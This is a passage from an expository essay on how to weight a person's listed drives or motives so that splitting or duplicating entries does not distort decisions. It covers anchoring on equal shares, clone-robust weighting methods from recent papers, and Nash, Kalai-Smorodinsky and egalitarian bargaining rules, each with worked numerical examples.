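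Jacobi and Hobbs conjectured that people start by giving every item in front of them an equal share, then adjust towards what they think but stop too soon. The weights end up too close together, and an objective with more items starts with a larger share. The employees' two sets of weights fitted this pattern.

In its simplest form, the idea is that the stated weight lies somewhere between the true weight and the equal share:

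stated weight = (1 − *a*) × true weight + *a* × equal share

Here *a* is the strength of the anchor, from 0 for a person who adjusts fully to 1 for a person who doesn't adjust at all. Suppose ambition's true weight is 0.4 and *a* is 0.5. When ambition is one of three items, its equal share is 0.33 and its stated weight is 0.37. When it is split in two, making four items, its combined equal share is 0.5 and its combined stated weight is 0.45. The stated weight is too low with the first list and too high with the second, so going back to the coarser list doesn't remove the error.

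If the model is right, two sets of answers from one person are enough to undo the effect. The stated weights differ by 0.083 and the equal shares by 0.167, so *a* must be one half. Subtracting half the equal share from either stated weight and doubling the remainder gives 0.4 again. Jacobi and Hobbs correct their employees' weights with a model based on the same conjecture. They examine how the correction affects the ranking of the plans and how much value a decision-maker would lose by using the uncorrected weights.

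Hierarchical weighting stops a split lower down from adding weight, because the facets of a drive such as ambition can only share the weight that drive already has. But people still anchor on equal shares at the top level, so the result depends on how many broad drives the describer listed there, including whether they counted comfort and family as one drive or two.

The correction also works poorly for the people Pöyhönen and colleagues found whose weights fall after a split. Splitting an item always increases its equal share, so a person who anchors on equal shares should never give the parts less total weight than the whole. Suppose someone gives ambition 0.45 as one item of three and a total of 0.40 as two items of four. Correcting both answers with an *a* of one half, borrowed from the rest of the group, changes them to 0.57 and 0.30, which widens the gap from 0.05 to 0.27. For such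 a person, a formula is less useful than Pöyhönen's advice, which is to ask for the weights both ways, point out where they disagree, and have the person explain which answer they meant.

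## Sharing weight among drives that are nearly the same

To conserve weight, a modeller has to decide which entries on a list belong to the same drive. This is easy for exact duplicates. If money and status have the same utility for every option, the modeller can treat them as one entry and split its weight between them. On a list of money, status and family, money and status then get a quarter each and family gets a half.

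Real motives usually overlap without being identical, and a rule that merges only identical entries handles them badly. Suppose we revise status's utility for part-time work from 0.5 to 0.49. Money and status are no longer identical, so each of the three drives gets a third of the weight, and family's share falls from a half to a third because of a difference of 0.01. If the rule instead merges entries that differ by less than 0.1, the same jump occurs at 0.1. Tolerances also produce chains, in which money is close enough to merge with status, and status with mastery, but money and mastery are too far apart.

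### Drives as points with distances between them

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) replace the yes-or-no question of whether two entries are duplicates with a distance between them. Their main application is to benchmarks for AI models, which combine a model's scores on many tasks into a single score. They treat each task as a voter and note that a benchmark's designer does not have to give every task an equal vote. Their problem is closer to ours than most election theory is, because their near-duplicates are rows of the table and need not be counted separately.

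A weighting function *f* takes any finite list *S* of points and gives each point *x* on it a weight *f*(*S*)(*x*), so that the weights add up to one. Writing *d*(*x*, *y*) for the distance between two drives, the properties that Berriaud and Wattenhofer ask for are:

- Positivity. Every drive gets some weight: *f*(*S*)(*x*) > 0.
- Symmetry. If we can rearrange the drives without changing any distance, drives that trade places get equal weights: *f*(*S*)(*x*) = *f*(*S*)(*σ*(*x*)) for every distance-preserving rearrangement *σ* of *S*.
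- Clone fairness. Drives that are close together get nearly equal weights: if *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *δ*, then |*f*(*S*)(*x*) − *f*(*S*)(*y*)| ≤ *ε*.
- Continuity. Small movements change the weights only slightly: if every drive moves by at most *δ*, no drive's weight changes by more than *ε*.
- Locality. Adding a near-duplicate of *x* hardly affects drives far from *x*: if *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *δ* and *d*(*x*, *z*) ≥ *α*, then |*f*(*S*)(*z*) − *f*(*S* ∪ {*x*′})(*z*)| ≤ *ε*.

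In the last three, for any positive tolerance *ε*, there must be a positive *δ* that achieves it. Drives start to count as unrelated at distance *α*.

Headcount weighting has the first four properties but not locality, because a second entry for ambition takes weight from every other drive on the list. Merging only identical entries violates continuity, as the change from 0.5 to 0.49 showed.

### Local voting, step by step

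Berriaud and Wattenhofer construct a function that has all five properties in Euclidean space, the ordinary space of straight-line distances, for any number of dimensions. They call it local voting because it treats every point of the space as a voter and the drives as candidates.

First, choose a radius *r* and draw a ball of that radius around each drive. On a line, the ball is an interval of length 2*r*. Next, give one vote to every point that lies in at least one ball, and let it divide that vote equally among the drives whose balls contain it. Finally, add up each drive's votes and divide by the total volume *V* that the balls cover:

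*g*ᵣ(*S*)(*x*) = (1/*V*) ∫ 1/*n*(*z*) d*z*

The integral runs over the ball around *x*, and *n*(*z*) is the number of drives within *r* of the point *z*. A near-duplicate's ball overlaps almost entirely with the original's, so the near-duplicate adds hardly any new votes and mostly shares the existing ones.

Suppose ambition is at 0 on a line, family is at 1 and comfort is at 1.1, with a radius of 0.5. Ambition's interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5, family's from 0.5 to 1.5 and comfort's from 0.6 to 1.6. Together they cover a length of 2.1. Ambition shares none of its interval, so its weight is 1/2.1, or about 0.476. Family gets all of the stretch from 0.5 to 0.6 and half of the stretch from 0.6 to 1.5, which it shares with comfort. That gives it 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 votes and a weight of about 0.262. By symmetry, comfort gets the same.

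If comfort moves towards family until the two coincide, ambition gets a weight of 1/2 and family and comfort get 1/4 each, as they would if we had merged the two and split the result. If comfort moves away until it is at 2 or beyond, no intervals overlap and each drive gets 1/3. Between these positions, ambition's weight is 1/(2 + *t*), where *t* is the gap between family and comfort, so it falls continuously from 1/2 to 1/3 as the gap grows.

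Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that local voting has all five properties, with *α* equal to 2*r*, the distance at which two balls stop overlapping.

On a line we can work out the overlaps by hand. In more dimensions, *n* drives can produce up to 2ⁿ separate regions of overlap, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by sampling. For each drive, their algorithm draws *k* random points from its ball, counts how many drives lie within *r* of each point, and averages one divided by that count. It then divides each drive's average by the sum of all the averages. Every weight is within *ε* of its true value, with probability at least 1 − *p*, if

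*k* ≥ (*n*² − 1)² / (2*ε*²*n*²) × ln(2*n*/*p*)

For three drives, an error of 0.01 and a probability of 95 per cent, that comes to about 170,000 points per drive. For ten drives, it is about 2.9 million. The number of points doesn't depend on the dimension of the space, and the running time is proportional to *k* times *n*² times the dimension. An ordinary computer can handle any list of drives a person is likely to write.

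### Fair shares against exact conservation

Locality protects only the drives that are far from a duplicate. One might want a stronger property, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer call class continuity. When a tight cluster replaces a drive, the cluster's total weight stays close to the drive's original weight, and every other drive keeps its weight. This is conserved weight for near-duplicates, and they show that it conflicts with fairness.

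When a person has two drives, family and ambition, a distance of 1 apart, symmetry gives each a weight of 1/2. If ambition is replaced with two drives very close together, mastery and money, both equally far from family, class continuity keeps their total weight near 1/2. Symmetry makes their weights equal, so each gets about 1/4. If status is then added, with money and status far closer to each other than either is to mastery, class continuity keeps the total weight of money and status near 1/4. Mastery still has about 1/4, and money and status have about 1/8 each.

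Suppose instead that the three facets had formed an equilateral triangle, all equally far from family. Symmetry would give them equal weights, and class continuity would keep their total at about 1/2, so each would get about 1/6.

As both arrangements shrink towards the point where ambition used to be, the differences among the facets become as small as we like, but mastery's weight stays near 1/4 in the first arrangement and near 1/6 in the second. Within the first arrangement, mastery keeps twice the weight of money even when the two are almost indistinguishable. Clone fairness and continuity therefore both fail. No weighting function on three-dimensional Euclidean space can satisfy symmetry, class continuity and clone fairness together.

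Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep fairness and accept the weaker requirement of locality, so copying a drive still raises its total weight if it has a neighbour. With the same radius of 0.5, two drives at 0 and 0.5 on a line each get half the weight. Adding an exact copy of the first drive raises its total, including the copy, to 0.556 and lowers the second drive's weight to 0.444. More copies bring the first drive's total closer to two thirds but never above it. A drive 1 or more away from the copies would keep exactly the weight it had.

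They insist on fairness partly to stop someone manipulating a dataset from planting near-copies that take the weight away from the original items. This is less of a worry for a list of drives, and fairness between near-duplicates matters little if we combine the drives by a weighted sum. When mastery and money have almost the same utilities, moving weight from one to the other barely changes any option's total, whereas moving weight from mastery to family can change which option wins. Exact conservation therefore looks like the better property to keep for weighted sums. Fairness matters more under rules that use each weight separately, such as following the strongest drive.

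### Weighting by nearest region

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) makes the opposite trade-off. It studies how developers train language models on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm fits a reward function that assigns each answer a number. The near-duplicates are answers, so they correspond to options and not to drives. (Near-duplicate options cause a separate problem in elections. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that every rule that reduces to majority voting between two options is vulnerable to them.) But the weights in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* could apply to any set of points.

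The usual algorithm is regularised maximum likelihood. It assumes that a person prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + e^*r*(*y*)), where *r* is the reward, and finds the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable, with a penalty on large values. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is not robust to approximate clones, meaning that an added answer can be arbitrarily close to an existing one and still change the rewards by more than a fixed amount.

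This happens because the fitted rewards, like an old voting rule called the Borda count, rank answers by their average win rate against everything in the dataset. The result therefore depends on which other answers appear there and how often. In an invented example, people prefer A to B 40 per cent of the time, A to C 85 per cent and B to C 60 per cent. A's average is 0.625 and B's is 0.6, so A ranks first. Adding a copy of A, which ties with A and has the same win rates against B and C, lowers A's average to 0.583. B's stays at 0.6, so B now ranks first.

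Procaccia and colleagues' remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. They prove that maximum likelihood with these weights is robust to approximate clones. They also ran a small test in which a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played the human judges. Adding near-duplicates changed the favourite topic from romance to art under the standard method, but left the rewards roughly the same under the weighted method. They present the test as an illustration and draw no conclusion about how common such duplicates are in practice.

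Their worked example uses a square with sides of length 1 and answers at three of its corners. The answers at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a weight of 0.375, and the one at (1, 0) has 0.25. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) changes the weights of the other two answers only slightly, to about 0.34 for (0, 0) and 0.24 for (1, 0). But the near-copy gets 0.395 and (1, 1) drops to 0.025, because only a thin strip along the square's edge is still closest to (1, 1).

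Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that this uneven split violates clone fairness and comes with a discontinuity. As the near-copy moves towards the corner, the original's weight shrinks towards zero. But when the two coincide, they split their region evenly, and the original's weight jumps to about 0.19. Local voting has no such jump, and it gives each of *n* drives a weight of at least 1/*n*².

The lopsided split does little harm for the purpose Procaccia and colleagues had in mind. People judge the two answers almost alike, so it hardly matters which one carries the weight. The same is true of a weighted sum of drives. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also object that the weights depend on where the space ends, which is a more serious problem for drives. If ambition, family and comfort are at 0, 1 and 1.1, and the space of possible motives runs from 0 to 1.1, their weights are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05.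 If it runs from 0 to 2, they are 0.25, 0.28 and 0.48. An engineer can choose limits for a space of text descriptions, but it is hard to see how anyone would choose them for the space of possible motives.

### Using only a table of distances

Local voting needs coordinates for the drives and ordinary straight-line distance. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that it violates symmetry even in a plane where distance is the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) remove this restriction with a method that needs only the distance between each pair of items.

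One method links every two drives that are no farther apart than a chosen threshold. Drives with exactly the same links, counting each drive as linked to itself, form a class. Every class gets the same total weight, split equally among its members. The method repeats this for all thresholds from zero to *α* and averages the results.

With ambition, family and comfort at the same distances as before and *α* equal to 1, thresholds below 0.1 link nothing, so each drive gets a third of the weight. Thresholds from 0.1 to 1 link family to comfort, so ambition gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Averaging the two cases in proportion to the range of thresholds each covers gives ambition 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/2, or about 0.483, and the others about 0.258 each. This requires no sampling, because the links change only when the threshold passes one of the distances in the table. Ten drives have 45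 distances between them, so there are at most 46 cases to average.

Berriaud and colleagues also limit how much weight someone can gain by adding near-copies of a drive. If someone adds any number of variants within a distance *ρ* of a drive on a list of *n*, the drive and its variants together get at most the combined weight that all drives within *α* of the original had before, plus 2*n*²*ρ*/*α*. This limit grows with *ρ* but not with the number of variants.

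Berriaud and colleagues have social media in mind, where a campaign can flood a feed with versions of one claim. They added 20 variants of one post to a simulated feed of 26 posts. With equal weights, the campaign took up nearly half the feed. With the new weights, it took up about as much as a few independent posts. But the feed also contained six similar posts from independent users, and these lost weight too. They acknowledge that no method based on distance can avoid this if the distance doesn't separate coordinated posts from genuine agreement. Comfort and family would lose weight in the same way if they are separate motives but the distance between them in the table is small.

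### Who shares weight with whom

Berriaud and colleagues' sharing coefficient explains why family has a weight of only 0.26 under local voting. It is the number of votes that one drive would gain if every point in the space ignored another. A point within reach of *k* drives gives each of them 1/*k* of a vote. If it ignored one of them, it would give each of the others 1/(*k* − 1), so the gain at that point is 1/(*k*(*k* − 1)).

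In the example on the line, family and comfort share the stretch from 0.6 to 1.5, where *k* is 2. The coefficient is 0.9 × 1/2 divided by 2.1, or about 0.214. The remaining 0.048 of family's weight is private, from the stretch that only family reaches. If we remove comfort, family gains the 0.214, and then the remaining weights rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.048) to make up for comfort's private weight. Family and ambition end up with 1/2 each.

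A drive can share less weight with its nearest neighbour than with a single drive farther away if the neighbour has near-duplicates. The neighbour and its near-duplicates divide the shared votes among them, so each one's coefficient can be smaller than that of the more distant drive.

The same idea doesn't carry over directly to the method based on links. Suppose money is linked to status and mastery, status and mastery are not linked to each other, and there are three other, unrelated drives. All six drives have different links, so each gets 1/6. If we remove status, money and mastery have the same links and form a class, so mastery's weight falls to 1/8 even though there are fewer drives. Berriaud and colleagues prove that every weighting of linked items that has symmetry and their form of locality produces a case like this. They therefore define the weight that one drive shares with another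 as the weight it loses when someone adds a copy of the other.

By that definition, the class-based weights involve too little sharing, because a drive shares nothing with a neighbour outside its class. Berriaud and colleagues instead split each drive's weight equally between that drive and its neighbours. Linked drives then always share something, but adding a copy can affect drives up to twice as many links away. They prove that this wider reach is unavoidable if the amount two drives share must strictly follow how much their neighbourhoods overlap.

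### Measuring the distance between motives

None of these papers measures a distance between motives. Berriaud and Wattenhofer assume that the user supplies a suitable distance, and the later paper leaves both the distance and *α* open. Applying these methods to drives therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of list with an arbitrary choice of distance and radius.

One way to measure the distance between two drives is by the difference between their utilities. If each row of the original table is a point in three dimensions, ambition is 0.93 from both comfort and family, which are only 0.14 apart. This is close to the spacing on the line. The weights calculated there give weighted sums of 0.560 for the post, 0.540 for home and 0.552 for part-time work, so the post wins. Researchers could instead measure similarity of meaning, using judgments like those Talevich and colleagues collected. Comfort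 and family differ in meaning, so all three drives might be far apart on that measure. Each would then get a third of the weight, and home would win.

Distances based on utilities also depend on which options are listed. Adding the badly paid fellowship raises the distance between money and status from zero to 0.7, and listing it twice, once with a spring start and once with an autumn start, raises it to 0.99. As this distance grows, both drives gain weight, even if the person has no intention of taking the fellowship.

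The radius matters as much as the distance. The following weights are for the same three points on the line.

| Radius | Ambition | Family | Comfort | Highest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Home |
| 0.2 | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.278 | Home |
| 0.3 | 0.462 | 0.269 | 0.269 | Part-time |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.262 | 0.262 | Post |
| 1 | 0.435 | 0.274 | 0.290 | Home |

The post wins for radii between 0.35 and 0.625. Home wins below 0.25 and above 0.775, and part-time work wins in the two gaps. A very large radius leads back to equal weights, because almost every point is within reach of all three drives. A modeller who weights by headcount may therefore consider the drives wholly unrelated or all the same. The number of dimensions can also change the winner. If we place the three drives in three-dimensional space, with the same distances and a radius of 0.5, ambition's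 weight drops from 0.476 to 0.465, and part-time work narrowly beats the post. The method based on links doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because it uses only the distances.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that averaging local voting over a range of radii preserves all five properties, so a single radius isn't necessary. But someone still has to choose the range and decide how much weight each radius gets.

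Even so, the exchange seems worthwhile. Adding another word for ambition now changes the result little, provided that it is close to the existing ones, and people who would write different lists may still agree on which motives are alike. They can also vary the radius to see whether the recommendation holds. In this example the recommendation changes with the radius, which is useful to know before someone turns down a job.

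### Adding the strength of a drive

These weights correct for duplication but don't measure how strong a drive is. Suppose the person also mildly likes window seats, and this drive is far from all the others on the line. With a radius of 0.5, it gets a weight of 0.32, the same as ambition and nearly twice as much as family, which shares weight with comfort.

The weights that Berriaud and colleagues give to social media posts have the same gap, because they ignore quality. Their paper leaves combining these weights with relevance scores to a later step. For drives, the simplest way to combine weight and strength is to multiply them. If *s*(*x*) is the strength of drive *x*, its final weight is *s*(*x*) × *f*(*S*)(*x*), divided by the sum of these products over all the drives. With strengths of 8 for ambition, 9 for family, 8 for comfort and 1 for window seats, the liking for window seats falls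 to about 5 per cent. Copying a drive remains harmless as long as the drive has no near neighbours, because each copy has the full strength of the original and the copies split one share.

Multiplying strengths by clone-robust weights gives the wrong result if the strengths already account for the overlap. Suppose a person gives ambition 0.6 and family 0.4, then splits ambition into three copies with 0.2 each. The clone-robust weights are 1/6 for each copy and 1/2 for family, so the products are 0.033 for each copy and 0.2 for family. Ambition ends up with a third of the total instead of 0.6, because the split strengths and the weights both correct for the same duplication. To avoid this, the person should rate each drive as if it were the only one on the list, with no fixed total to divide. The experiments on splitting suggest that people who divide a fixed total account for the overlap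 only partly, in which case both the raw ratings and the products are wrong.

The method also can't distinguish copying a drive from dividing it into parts. The wishes for a new roof, a holiday and a child's savings are at a distance of zero, just as three names for one wish would be, but their strengths add up. Applying the weights to them gives the pay rise only a fraction of the influence it should have, so someone has to check what each entry stands for before measuring the distances between entries.

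## Adding utilities and bargaining between drives

The right weights in a weighted sum depend on whether a drive has been copied or divided into parts, and a reader can't always tell which from a table of utilities. Several rules from bargaining theory respond to splits differently from a sum, and one of them can handle both kinds of split with the same weights.

John Nash founded bargaining theory in 1950 with a model of people who must agree unanimously on an outcome. If they fail, they get a fixed outcome called the disagreement point, so each party judges a proposal by its gain over that point. Here the parties are drives, and the model only supplies formulas for weighing their gains against each other, since drives don't literally negotiate.

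### Four rules

Let *u*ᵢ(*o*) be drive *i*'s utility for option *o*, and *d*ᵢ its utility at the disagreement point. Its gain is *g*ᵢ(*o*) = *u*ᵢ(*o*) − *d*ᵢ. Let *b*ᵢ be the largest gain the drive could get from any option that leaves no drive worse off than disagreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys these rules among others:

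- The sum. Choose the option with the largest *u*₁(*o*) + … + *u*ₙ(*o*).
- The Nash solution. Among the options that leave no drive with a loss, choose the one with the largest product of gains, *g*₁(*o*) × … × *g*ₙ(*o*).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Give every drive the same fraction of its best possible gain, so that *g*₁(*o*)/*b*₁ = … = *g*ₙ(*o*)/*b*ₙ, and make that fraction as large as possible.
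- The egalitarian solution. Give every drive the same gain, so that *g*₁(*o*) = … = *g*ₙ(*o*), and make that gain as large as possible.

Where exact equality is out of reach, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions make the smallest fraction or the smallest gain as large as possible.

Weights multiply the utilities in a sum, but in the Nash solution they are exponents on the gains, which gives *g*₁(*o*)^*w*₁ × … × *g*ₙ(*o*)^*w*ₙ. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can be weighted in more than one way, and Kıbrıs mentions a class of asymmetric versions by Dubra. The simplest way, used below, makes each drive's fraction proportional to its weight. Similarly, the egalitarian solution can be weighted by making each drive's gain proportional to its weight.

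The rules also differ in whether they compare one drive's utilities with another's. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − *t*, the candidate's is *t*, and both get nothing if the talks fail. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all set the tariff at 1/2. Kıbrıs then doubles the Union's payoff numbers, which doesn't change what the Union wants. The first two solutions stay at 1/2, but the egalitarian tariff rises to 2/3 because the Union now seems to gain twice as much from every concession. Maximizing the sum of these new payoffs would set the tariff at 0.

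With the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, we no longer need to assume that 0.9 for ambition and 0.9 for family stand for the same amount of satisfaction. This is a considerable advantage for a model of inner drives, since nobody knows how to check that assumption.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that their solution for two parties is the only one that satisfies four axioms, three of which are Nash's. Kıbrıs explains that Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to Nash's fourth axiom, which requires that removing options the parties didn't choose leaves the result unchanged. They required instead that new options never harm a party if the other party's best possible gain stays the same.

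### Dividing free time

Suppose a person gives a share *x* of their free time to ambition and the remaining 1 − *x* to comfort. Each drive's utility is its share. If the drives don't reach an agreement, the time is wasted and both get zero utility.

The Nash solution maximises the product *x*(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 1/2. The egalitarian solution requires *x* = 1 − *x*, and so does the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because each drive's best possible gain is all of the time. Both therefore also give 1/2. The sum *x* + (1 − *x*) is 1 for every division, so every division maximises it. If the drives had even slightly different weights, maximising the weighted sum would give all the time to the heavier one.

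In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd objects to this all-or-nothing behaviour in a similar case. A banker who plans to give away most of her earnings has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. In Lloyd's numerical version, each theory assigns its own cause five times the value of the other. If *h* per cent of the money goes to health, the expected value is 260 + 0.8*h*, which is highest when health gets everything. Lloyd finds a 60/40 split more appropriate, and the weighted Nash solution gives that split if value is linear in money under both theories and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome.

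If comfort is listed twice, as "rest" and "relaxation", the same hours satisfy both. With equal weights, the sum becomes *x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 − *x*, which is largest when ambition gets no time. The Nash product becomes *x*(1 − *x*)². Its derivative is (1 − *x*)(1 − 3*x*), so the maximum is at *x* = 1/3, and ambition's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions stay at 1/2, because the second copy only repeats the condition *x* = 1 − *x*.

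Suppose instead that comfort splits into naps and television, and an hour spent on one is lost to the other. Ambition's share *x* and their shares *y* and *z* then satisfy *x* + *y* + *z* = 1. The sum of the utilities is still 1 for every division. The Nash product *xyz* is largest when each share is 1/3. Each drive could have all the time, so giving each an equal fraction of its maximum also gives each a third, as does giving each an equal gain. Under all three bargaining rules, ambition's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

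Lloyd describes a similar pattern in how people invest. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, and those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks. They divide their money evenly among the funds, just as an unweighted bargaining rule divides the time here evenly among the drives.

If comfort's total weight is conserved when it is split, ambition's share returns to 1/2 in both cases. Ambition has a weight of 1/2, and comfort's two entries have 1/4 each. For the copies, the Nash product is *x*^(1/2) × (1 − *x*)^(1/4) × (1 − *x*)^(1/4), which equals *x*^(1/2) × (1 − *x*)^(1/2) and is largest at *x* = 1/2. For naps and television, the product *x*^(1/2) × *y*^(1/4) × *z*^(1/4) is largest when the shares equal the weights, so *x* is again 1/2.

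The weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when comfort is divided. But with two copies of comfort, it requires *x* ÷ 1/2 = (1 − *x*) ÷ 1/4, so *x* = 2/3 and comfort gets 1/3 of the time. Halving each copy's weight halves its claim, even though the unweighted rule already ignores duplicates and gives the copies no extra time. With ten copies, comfort would get 1/11 of the time.

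| Ambition's share | Sum | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort listed once | Any | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copied, equal weights | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copied, conserved weight | Any | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Divided, equal weights | Any | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Divided, conserved weight | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding utilities gives the original answer only if copies of a drive share its weight, while the parts of a divided drive each keep its full weight. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions require the opposite. Only the Nash solution gives the original answer when the weight is shared in both cases.

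The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also depends on whether the parts' shares are negotiable. Suppose the person always follows a nap with an equal amount of television. Each part can then have at most half of the free time, so when comfort gets 1 − *x*, each part gets a fraction 1 − *x* of its best possible gain. The unweighted solution is 1/2, as it was for copies, even though naps and television still compete for the same hours.

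### Why the exponents work for both kinds of split

The result for copies has a one-line proof. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the Nash solution to combine moral theories, with the person's credence in each theory as its exponent. If two identical copies of a theory have credences *α* and *β* and a gain of *g*, their contribution to the product is

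*g*^*α* × *g*^*β* = *g*^(*α* + *β*)

which is what a single theory with their combined credence would contribute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. They count it as an advantage over My Favourite Theory, which lacks it, as Sophie's case showed.

A similar argument covers dividing. Let comfort's gain be *g*, and let naps get a fraction *s* of it and television 1 − *s*. If their weights are *α* and *β*, they contribute

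(*sg*)^*α* × ((1 − *s*)*g*)^*β* = *s*^*α*(1 − *s*)^*β* × *g*^(*α* + *β*)

The factor in *s* depends only on how naps and television share comfort's time. We can maximize it separately, whatever *g* is, which leaves the problem we had before comfort was divided. The argument requires that the parts can share a large gain in the same proportions as a small one. It would fail if, for example, television could be watched only in two-hour blocks.

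Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising a weighted sum of logarithms, *w*₁ log *g*₁(*o*) + … + *w*ₙ log *g*ₙ(*o*). This explains the difference from plain addition. Halving a drive's gain from every option lowers the logarithm of each gain by log 2, which doesn't affect which option is best. In a plain sum, the same change would halve the drive's influence.

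For the same reason, it no longer matters whether a modeller rescales the parts' utilities to the original drive's range. This reasoning does not apply to splitting a drive into facets that rank the options differently, because their gains are not fixed multiples of the original gain.

### Copies as hidden weights

Bargaining theorists have studied the effect of duplicating players, which they call replication. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, studied the solutions that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, which requires equal treatment of parties in equal positions. These are the weighted Nash solutions, and Kalai showed that they are exactly the solutions produced by replicating the players under the unweighted rule.

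If ambition appears *m* times in the list and comfort *n* times, the unweighted product is *g*₁^*m* × *g*₂^*n*. Taking the (*m* + *n*)th root doesn't move the maximum, and it leaves exponents of *m*/(*m* + *n*) and *n*/(*m* + *n*). Three entries for ambition and two for comfort are therefore equivalent to weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Irrational weights require a limit of longer and longer lists, as Thomson and Lensberg (1989) note in *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition*.

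Kalai's theorem also implies that if a list of motives duplicates some more than others, applying the unweighted Nash solution to it amounts to using a weighted solution. Leaving the weights out is therefore not a neutral default, because the duplication introduces weights that nobody chose.

For two parties, such as two drives, *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) explains what a chosen weight entitles each one to. The explanation uses a lottery that each party wins with a probability equal to its weight. The winner gets its best possible outcome and the other gets its disagreement utility. Anbarci and Sun require the bargain to give each party at least its expected payoff from this lottery. They prove that only the Nash solution with those weights satisfies both this requirement and Nash's axiom about removing unchosen options.

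If ambition has a weight of 0.6, it gets at least 60 per cent of its best possible gain. It can get much more when there is a good compromise. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two theories assign utilities of 1 and 0 to one option, 0 and 1 to a second, and 0.7 each to a third. The Nash solution is the third option for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7.

Kalai also noted that replication leaves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution unchanged, as the free-time example showed for copies. Thomson (1986), in *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, disputed the notion of replication behind this result. In Kalai's version, every agent of a player receives the player's whole gain. Thomson considers it more natural to let the player's agents divide the gain among themselves however they like, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then changes. According to the zbMATH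 review, Kalai's version suits only "state-controlled economies", because it restricts the agents' behaviour too much.

The dispute is easy to understand if the players are people or firms. A company that sends two negotiators instead of one still has only one profit, and both negotiators' gains have to come out of it. In *Replication invariance on NTU games*, Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001) keep both concepts, which they call conflictual and non-conflictual replication. These seem to match dividing and copying. They extend both concepts from pure bargaining, where only the whole group can agree on anything, to games in which smaller coalitions can also act.

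Neither concept is the natural one for drives, because a single list can contain both duplicates and drives that compete with each other. Suppose comfort is split into "rest", "relaxation" and "television". The first two are names for the same thing, and television competes with it for time. With equal weights, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives ambition 1/3. With conserved weights of 1/2 for ambition and 1/6 for each of the others, it gives ambition 3/5. To restore the original 1/2, the modeller would have to sort the entries and weight them by hand. The Nash solution with conserved weights gives 1/2 to ambition, 1/3 to rest and relaxation together, and 1/6 to television. The duplicate name affects the division within comfort but not ambition's share.

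Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive from a set of axioms a family of solutions in which a group of *c* members has bargaining power proportional to *c*^*α*, for some constant *α* of at least zero. Values of *α* between 0 and 1 are a compromise between counting members and ignoring their number. If ambition has three entries and comfort has one, and we use these powers as Nash exponents, ambition's share of the free time is 3/4 when *α* is 1, about 0.63 when *α* is 1/2, and 1/2 when *α* is 0. For copies of a drive, *α* should be zero, but someone still has to identify which entries belong to the same group.

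### Where the gains start

The proof of clone independence assumes that each drive's gain is the same before and after the split. Gains depend on the disagreement point, which in negotiations between people is what happens if talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that for moral theories there is "not obviously any empirical fact of the matter" about what that point is, and the same holds for drives.

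They suggest that the disagreement point could be each theory's lowest available utility, which they call the anti-utopia point. They also suggest a lottery that selects which theory to follow, with each theory's probability equal to the person's credence in it, or something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

The choice of disagreement point can decide the outcome, even in the earlier example with lotteries left aside. With equal weights and utilities measured from zero, the products are 0.054 for the post, 0.144 for home and 0.18 for part-time work, so part-time work wins. If the person stays at home when the drives fail to agree, neither alternative benefits comfort or family, so home wins. If the person instead keeps a present job worth 0.55 to ambition, 0.1 to comfort and 0.2 to family, only the post is better for every drive, so it wins.

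Splitting a drive can move the disagreement point even when the exponents are right. In the free-time example, suppose disagreement means picking an entry on the list at random and letting it decide. If each drive has one entry, ambition and comfort each get half the time on average, but if comfort has two entries, ambition gets only a third. These average shares already add up to all the time, so no agreement can give both drives more, and ambition's share is 1/3 whatever the exponents. To prevent this, splitting comfort must leave its total chance of being picked unchanged, as well as its total exponent.

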